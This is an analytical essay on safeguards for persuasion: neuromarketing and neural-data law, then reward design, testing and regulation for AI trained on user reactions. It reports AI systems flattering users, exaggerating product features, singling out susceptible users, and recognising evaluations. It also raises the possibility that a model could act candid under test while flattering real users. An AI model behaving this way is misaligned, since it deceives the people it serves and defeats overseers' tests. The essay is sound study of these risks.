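Laws can bind people who never joined an association, but most of the relevant ones protect the person wearing the sensor. France restricts the technology most. Since 2011, Article 16-14 of its Civil Code has allowed brain imaging only for medical purposes, scientific research and expert evidence in court, with the person's written consent. A company can't scan French shoppers just to choose an advertisement, even if they agree. The article doesn't define brain imaging, so it is unclear whether EEG counts, and it doesn't cover dials. It is also hard to enforce against a company that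 has the scans done abroad, because nobody can tell from an advertisement that scans were used to choose it.

Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Colorado requires consent before a company processes such data, but its definition covers only data that someone uses, or intends to use, to identify a person. A firm that averages 40 people's brain recordings to test a commercial isn't trying to identify anyone, so the amendment may not apply to it. California's definition has no such condition, and people there can tell businesses above a certain size to limit how they use the data. But the definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it probably doesn't cover a mood that software infers from a face. State officials enforce both laws, and individuals can't sue a company just for misusing their neural data.

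Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change, bought a brain-recording headset from the American company Emotiv. Emotiv stored his recordings, and he couldn't export them without paying for a licence. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The ruling is a strong precedent for customers who want control of their own recordings, but it does not protect people who see an advertisement that a company improved with other people's recordings.

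One US policy does concern the audience. In 1974 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, declared subliminal messages contrary to the public interest because they were intended to deceive, whether or not they worked. A station that broadcasts them risks its licence in principle, but when a Republican advertisement briefly flashed the word "RATS" during the 2000 presidential campaign, the commission questioned stations and took no further action. The policy doesn't extend to websites or apps. It also covers only messages that people can't consciously perceive, so it doesn't apply to a spoken line that scored 90 on the dials.

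UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-therapeutic use on children and young people, and urges governments to regulate products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. Such regulation could protect people outside the test, but the recommendation has no legal force until governments write it into law.

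### What never became standard

None of these professional codes requires any of the following protections for the public, although each has a partial counterpart.

| Missing safeguard | Nearest existing practice | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A check on outcomes before release | Voluntary tests, such as those of comprehension at *Sesame Street* | Everyone whose broadcaster or campaign doesn't choose to run one |
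| Limits on tuning messages for vulnerable audiences | Parental consent for children who take part in tests | Children who only see the finished product |
| Disclosure that a message was tuned | Disclosure of methods when researchers publish results | Messages based on unpublished results |
| Independent audits of effects | Audits of ratings services | Changes in programmes, opinions or behaviour |

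The second row would apply to the makers of CoComelon. A parent can refuse to let a child sit in front of the company's distraction screen, and a researcher must respect the refusal. Some places, such as Quebec, restrict advertising to children, but such laws don't govern how a company uses test results to make a cartoon harder to look away from.

Incentives explain much of the pattern. The researchers who wrote the codes lose business when participants stay away or clients stop trusting the results, but they lose nothing directly when a well-tested message misleads someone who wasn't in the test. Disclosure would also make the product less valuable, because politicians pay for lines that sound sincere, and a line would sound less sincere with a notice that it had been tested on 40 people.

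Free speech law explains why there are no limits on content better than it explains why there is no requirement to disclose testing. American broadcasters may not censor candidates' advertisements, even false ones, and in 2016 a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against false campaign statements. A law against true statements that had tested well would be much less likely to survive in court. But courts have allowed laws that make political advertisements name their sponsors, so they might also allow a requirement to disclose testing.

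Such a notice might not help much, just as labelling an answer as AI-written didn't reduce its influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. If nearly every serious campaign tests its advertisements, nearly all of those advertisements would carry the notice, and voters couldn't use it to tell a clarified message from a deceptive one. Publishing the rejected versions would be more informative. A voter who saw that a company had considered "stricter limits on old plants" and chosen "phasing out older plants" would learn something about what the company preferred not to promise.

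Voluntary membership also keeps the codes weak. An association that imposed costly checks on its members would give firms outside it an advantage. AAPOR says its standards also apply to non-members, but it can only publicise their violations. David Johnson, Strategic Vision's chief executive, rejected even that. In Research Live's *Strategic Vision chief vows legal action over AAPOR rap*, he compared it to a private club objecting to his clothes while he played on a public golf course. He threatened to sue. The risk of lawsuits had already shaped AAPOR's procedures. HuffPost reports that AAPOR's lawyers recommended explicit, uniform rules in the 1970s to reduce that risk. A refusal to disclose a question's wording is easier to prove than manipulation of the public, so a cautious association has good reason to limit its rules to disclosure.

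### The case that stricter rules were unnecessary

The industry's best defence is that its methods are too weak to need more control, but the foundation's project wasn't designed to test this. Stipp and Woodard wrote that exaggerated sales claims had encouraged a belief that neuromarketers could manipulate people's subconscious desires against their will, and that the project had found no support for that belief. The project compared firms' reports on finished commercials and had academics review the firms' methods. Nobody measured whether the firms' advice made a commercial more persuasive or led anyone to buy something they later regretted.

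Scholz and colleagues' pooled brain-scan data support the defence better, because scans helped so little in choosing between two messages that an expensive safeguard would be hard to justify. The people who wrote the codes could add that advertisers compete, so one company's gain from testing may partly cancel another's, and that the law already forbids false claims about products.

This reasoning works for a single brain scan but not for years of repeated selection. A newsroom can act for years on a difference between topics that is too small to see in one evening's ratings. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people, so a limit on targeting vulnerable audiences could matter even if most people were immune. Regulators don't always wait for proof of a strong effect. The Federal Communications Commission condemned subliminal messages without deciding whether they worked.

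The firms also can't easily claim to be harmless while selling their methods as powerful. Luntz's company advertised that its dials guaranteed perfection, and the foundation that found no support for fears of manipulation told advertisers in the same publication that it would be "competitive folly" to put off learning about neuromarketing. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a method can be useful to advertisers without overriding anyone's will, but they leave open how much influence the methods have. An industry association could measure that influence by choosing a few campaigns at random each year and showing the original and tuned versions to separate groups of people. Detecting a small difference would take thousands of people per version, which would be expensive for one firm, but the industry could afford it by sharing the cost.

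## Which safeguards exist for AI trained on reactions

An AI company can measure a new version's effect on people far more cheaply than an advertising association could, because it already runs A/B tests. It can also intervene when it collects reactions, when it turns them into a reward and when it decides whether to release the resulting model. Companies use some of these safeguards, mostly by choice. Much of the evidence for the safeguards comes from simulations and small experiments.

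### Which reactions to use, and when

The most direct safeguard is to leave some reactions out of training. A company that never scores tone of voice can't directly reward a model for making users sound a certain way. Users also keep more control, since they can decide whether to press a thumbs-up but not whether their voice shakes. Meta's decision not to use predicted thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward shows that a company can drop one signal and still train on others. But signals overlap. Someone who sounds happier when a chatbot flatters them will probably also keep talking, so a company that ignores tone of voice but rewards long conversations may still train the model to flatter.

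Who gives the rating may also matter. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. A user who believes something false will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may not share the belief. Thumbs-up ratings normally come from the person who asked. The researchers haven't tested the conjecture, and independent raters have the disadvantage of never finding out whether the advice worked.

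Users often do find out, which is a reason to ask them again later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a shopping chatbot. One learned from ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings they gave after seeing whether the product met their needs. The researchers then tested both on 200 people, who had to find products with particular features, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about those features only from the chatbot.

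| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test of immediate ratings would have revealed nothing wrong with the first chatbot, although its training had encouraged it to claim features that products didn't have. The second chatbot's training encouraged exaggeration less. A language model simulated the outcomes used in that training and could do so without seeing the chatbot's sales talk, so describing a product more attractively didn't improve the outcome.

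The participants learned the outcome, a plain fact about a product, within the same session. In a real survey a week later, many people wouldn't reply, and some would never have discovered the mistake. In the rated Claude conversations, users didn't give lower ratings for false beliefs they still held, so asking them again would help only if they had since changed their minds.

Waiting also conflicts with fast training. At the five-hour pace that Jackson and colleagues describe, Cursor would release more than 30 further versions of Composer before the first answers arrived a week later. A company could still use those answers to correct later versions, but it would have to slow down to use them in deciding on each release.

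### What to change in the reward

A company can limit how much users' ratings count. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams traced the faulty GPT-4o update to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Suppose praising a bad plan loses *L* points on the primary signal and gains *G* points on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, praise raises the total when *wG* is greater than (1 − *w*)*L*, so the company has to keep *w* below *L*/(*L* + *G*). With the earlier example's loss of 1 and gain of 2, the limit is one third. If praise gains 9 points from an especially lonely user, the limit falls to one tenth. A cap that is safe for every user may therefore be so low that ratings have little effect.

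Another common safeguard penalises a model for moving away from a trusted one, as Meta did with its advertisement writer. Shapira and colleagues explain why sycophancy can grow despite the penalty. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal trained model multiplies the trusted model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the trusted model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the reward for agreeing is 1 point higher than the reward for correcting the user. With β at 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 40%. Doubling β limits it to 29%, but no finite β brings it back to 20%.

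They propose subtracting a further penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing this agreement is β × ln(*M*₁/*M*₀), where *M*₁ is the average of e^(reward/β) over the trusted model's agreeing answers and *M*₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the example, this penalty is exactly 1 point, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. The model still agrees 20% of the time because the method only prevents an increase.

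A company can apply the penalty only if it knows that a claim is false and can recognise when the model agrees with it, including through hints or selective emphasis. A model in training may learn to agree in ways that escape detection. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty is the smallest sufficient change, but they didn't train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system chose among several answers.

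They did measure how often such a correction might be needed. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common, while on the others it became rarer. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on the question.

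Adding a separate reward for accuracy works best where a program can check the answer, as with code or mathematics. For personal advice, a company has to rely on later reports of wellbeing or on a judge's opinion. Pushing hard against flattery can also make answers too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic says that sycophancy is markedly lower than in the previous version but that these "wet blanket" answers have increased slightly. A company that tracked only flattery would miss this increase.

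### Looking for the users an average hides

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025 and published estimates that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, which on the same basis is 1.2 million people. These figures are useful for planning help, but they don't show whether ChatGPT caused the problems or whether one version made them worse. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare similar users who had been randomly given different versions.

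A company comparing two versions of an AI has to define groups of users in advance, for example by age, hours of use or signs of distress in earlier conversations. It can't simply compare the worst results under each version. If 5% of users have regrets whichever version they use, the worst-off 2% all have regrets under both, and the comparison shows no difference.

Labels that help testers protect vulnerable people require sensitive data and could also help a model exploit those people. A company can reduce this risk by giving the labels to testers and keeping them out of training. Some risk remains, because a chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to identify susceptible users from their background information without such labels.

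### OpenAI's promises about releases

In May 2025, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to explain known limitations when announcing updates. It planned to let volunteers try some models early.

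The failure behind these promises may have been worse than OpenAI said. The company reported that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the new version. Restoring the previous version didn't fully solve the problem either, because it was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described as too sycophantic.

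OpenAI has kept some of its promises. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. In October, OpenAI introduced new tests for emotional reliance and mental health in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card.

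Whether OpenAI has kept the central promise is much harder to establish. The best evidence would be a version that users liked but OpenAI rejected because its testers objected, and the public would normally never hear of one. According to four employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, writing that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Managers were therefore under pressure to weigh popularity heavily again, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

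That August, OpenAI had written that it didn't judge ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. A spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company does watch whether users return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Someone may return because the last answer helped, or because they have grown dependent on the chatbot. In OpenAI's month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but the result is still a good reason to measure wellbeing separately from return visits.

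### Tests that models can recognise

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a better test of emotional reliance than a fixed list of questions. Simulated users hold long conversations with the model and adapt what they say to its answers. OpenAI then reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, and Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score may still hide serious failures, because a conversation with 49 acceptable replies and one dangerous reply is 98% compliant. It also doesn't measure what happens to a person after the conversation.

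Anthropic tests for related problems. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, it describes testing how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and working to reduce sycophancy. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on a standard set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing.

Good results are less reassuring if a model shows awareness of being tested. When OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found it in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Anthropic similarly found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished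 tests from real use, although this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

These findings come mostly from tests of deception and unauthorised actions, so they don't show that a chatbot hides flattery from testers. But a model trained on real users' reactions could learn to be candid in anything that looks like a test and flattering everywhere else. Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. For its coding tasks, OpenAI kept each earlier conversation and had Astra produce a new final turn. Another model, asked to pick the real version, chose Astra's 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. A company could test sycophancy the same way, by replaying conversations up to the point where a user asks who was right in a quarrel.

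### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest ban on manipulation. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission recognised in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulation from human feedback without anyone intending it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

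The harm condition probably excludes most flattery. A chatbot that talks someone out of apologising to a friend is unlikely to meet it, but one that encourages a patient to stop taking essential medicine might. Article 5 also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness.

The Act also bars employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't have a voice assistant monitor its staff for frustration, for example, but a company may offer similar technology to people at home. The Act treats permitted emotion recognition as high-risk and requires those who use it to inform the people exposed to it. Both sets of duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission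 proposed delaying the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027. The emotion rules don't cover most current live-reaction training, because thumbs-up ratings and ordinary text aren't biometric data.

American state laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with warnings and emergencies. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that the companion isn't human. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements, adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, and lets people who have been harmed sue. An early draft of the California law came closer to regulating training by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that provision. A Washington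 State bill introduced in January 2026 proposed similar limits on manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services that would generally require providers to get a user's separate consent before training on their conversations. Providers also could not design a service to replace social contact or make users dependent, and they would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Consent would give people control over their own data, but it wouldn't protect later users from what the model learned from those who agreed.

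Nine states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users by mid-October 2026. Eight attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October, following Florida's in June. The October suits accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026). The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

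These are allegations, and proving them will be difficult. A sycophantic model could look much the same to users whether it resulted from a deliberate plan to create dependency or a badly chosen reward. Internal messages and A/B results could help distinguish the two, and the states can seek these records in court. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. California sued separately in November, but the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns experimental AI agents that attacked another company, not training on users' reactions.

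### A release decision with numbers

Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the share of users who approve of it from 60% to 63%. A week later, the share who regret following its advice has risen from 5% to 6%, and the whole increase comes from 2% of users. Regret in that group must have risen from 5% to 55% to raise the average by 1 point. In a service with 10 million users, 100,000 more people would regret following the chatbot's advice.

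| Safeguard | What it would probably show | Would it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test of approval | A 3-point improvement | No, it favours release |
| General sycophancy test | Little change, if few prompts trigger the behaviour | Probably not |
| Expert testers, 50 conversations | A 64% chance of meeting the behaviour at least once | Only if they recognise it and managers listen |
| Survey of all users after a week | Regret up 1 point | Only if regret counts for more than three times as much as approval |
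| Survey by group after a week | A much larger rise in one group | Yes, if the company has set a limit for each group |

The figure for expert testers is based on an assumed 2% chance that each conversation triggers the behaviour. The real chance is probably lower, because professional testers seldom write like the people most at risk. A cap on user feedback or a penalty for moving away from a trusted model might have prevented the behaviour during training, but neither would detect it afterwards.

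To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in approval, the company needs about 4,100 users per version. To detect the rise in regret, it needs about 8,100 completed surveys per version, which means asking 81,000 people if one in ten replies. So a test large enough to show that users like the new version can easily be too small to show that more of them regret using it.

Dividing users into groups makes the harm easier to find, even if the company can't accurately identify the 2% who are susceptible. In the earlier example, about 11% of all users mentioned being lonely, and about 14% of those were susceptible. Regret in this group would rise from 5% to about 12%. The company could detect that increase with about 245 replies per version from the group. At the same response rate, that means giving each version to about 21,500 users.

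The company would then have to decide whether to release the new version. A manager who looked only at the averages could argue that it pleases three people for each one it harms. A rule fixed in advance, such as allowing no group's regret to rise by more than 5 points, would block the release. The rule would also delay any real improvement for the other 98%, so the company would have good reason to find the harmful behaviour and retrain the model.

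The test also exposes the people who try the new version to its harm. Giving that version to 81,000 users would leave about 810 more people with regrets than the old version would, and giving it to 21,500 would leave about 215 more.
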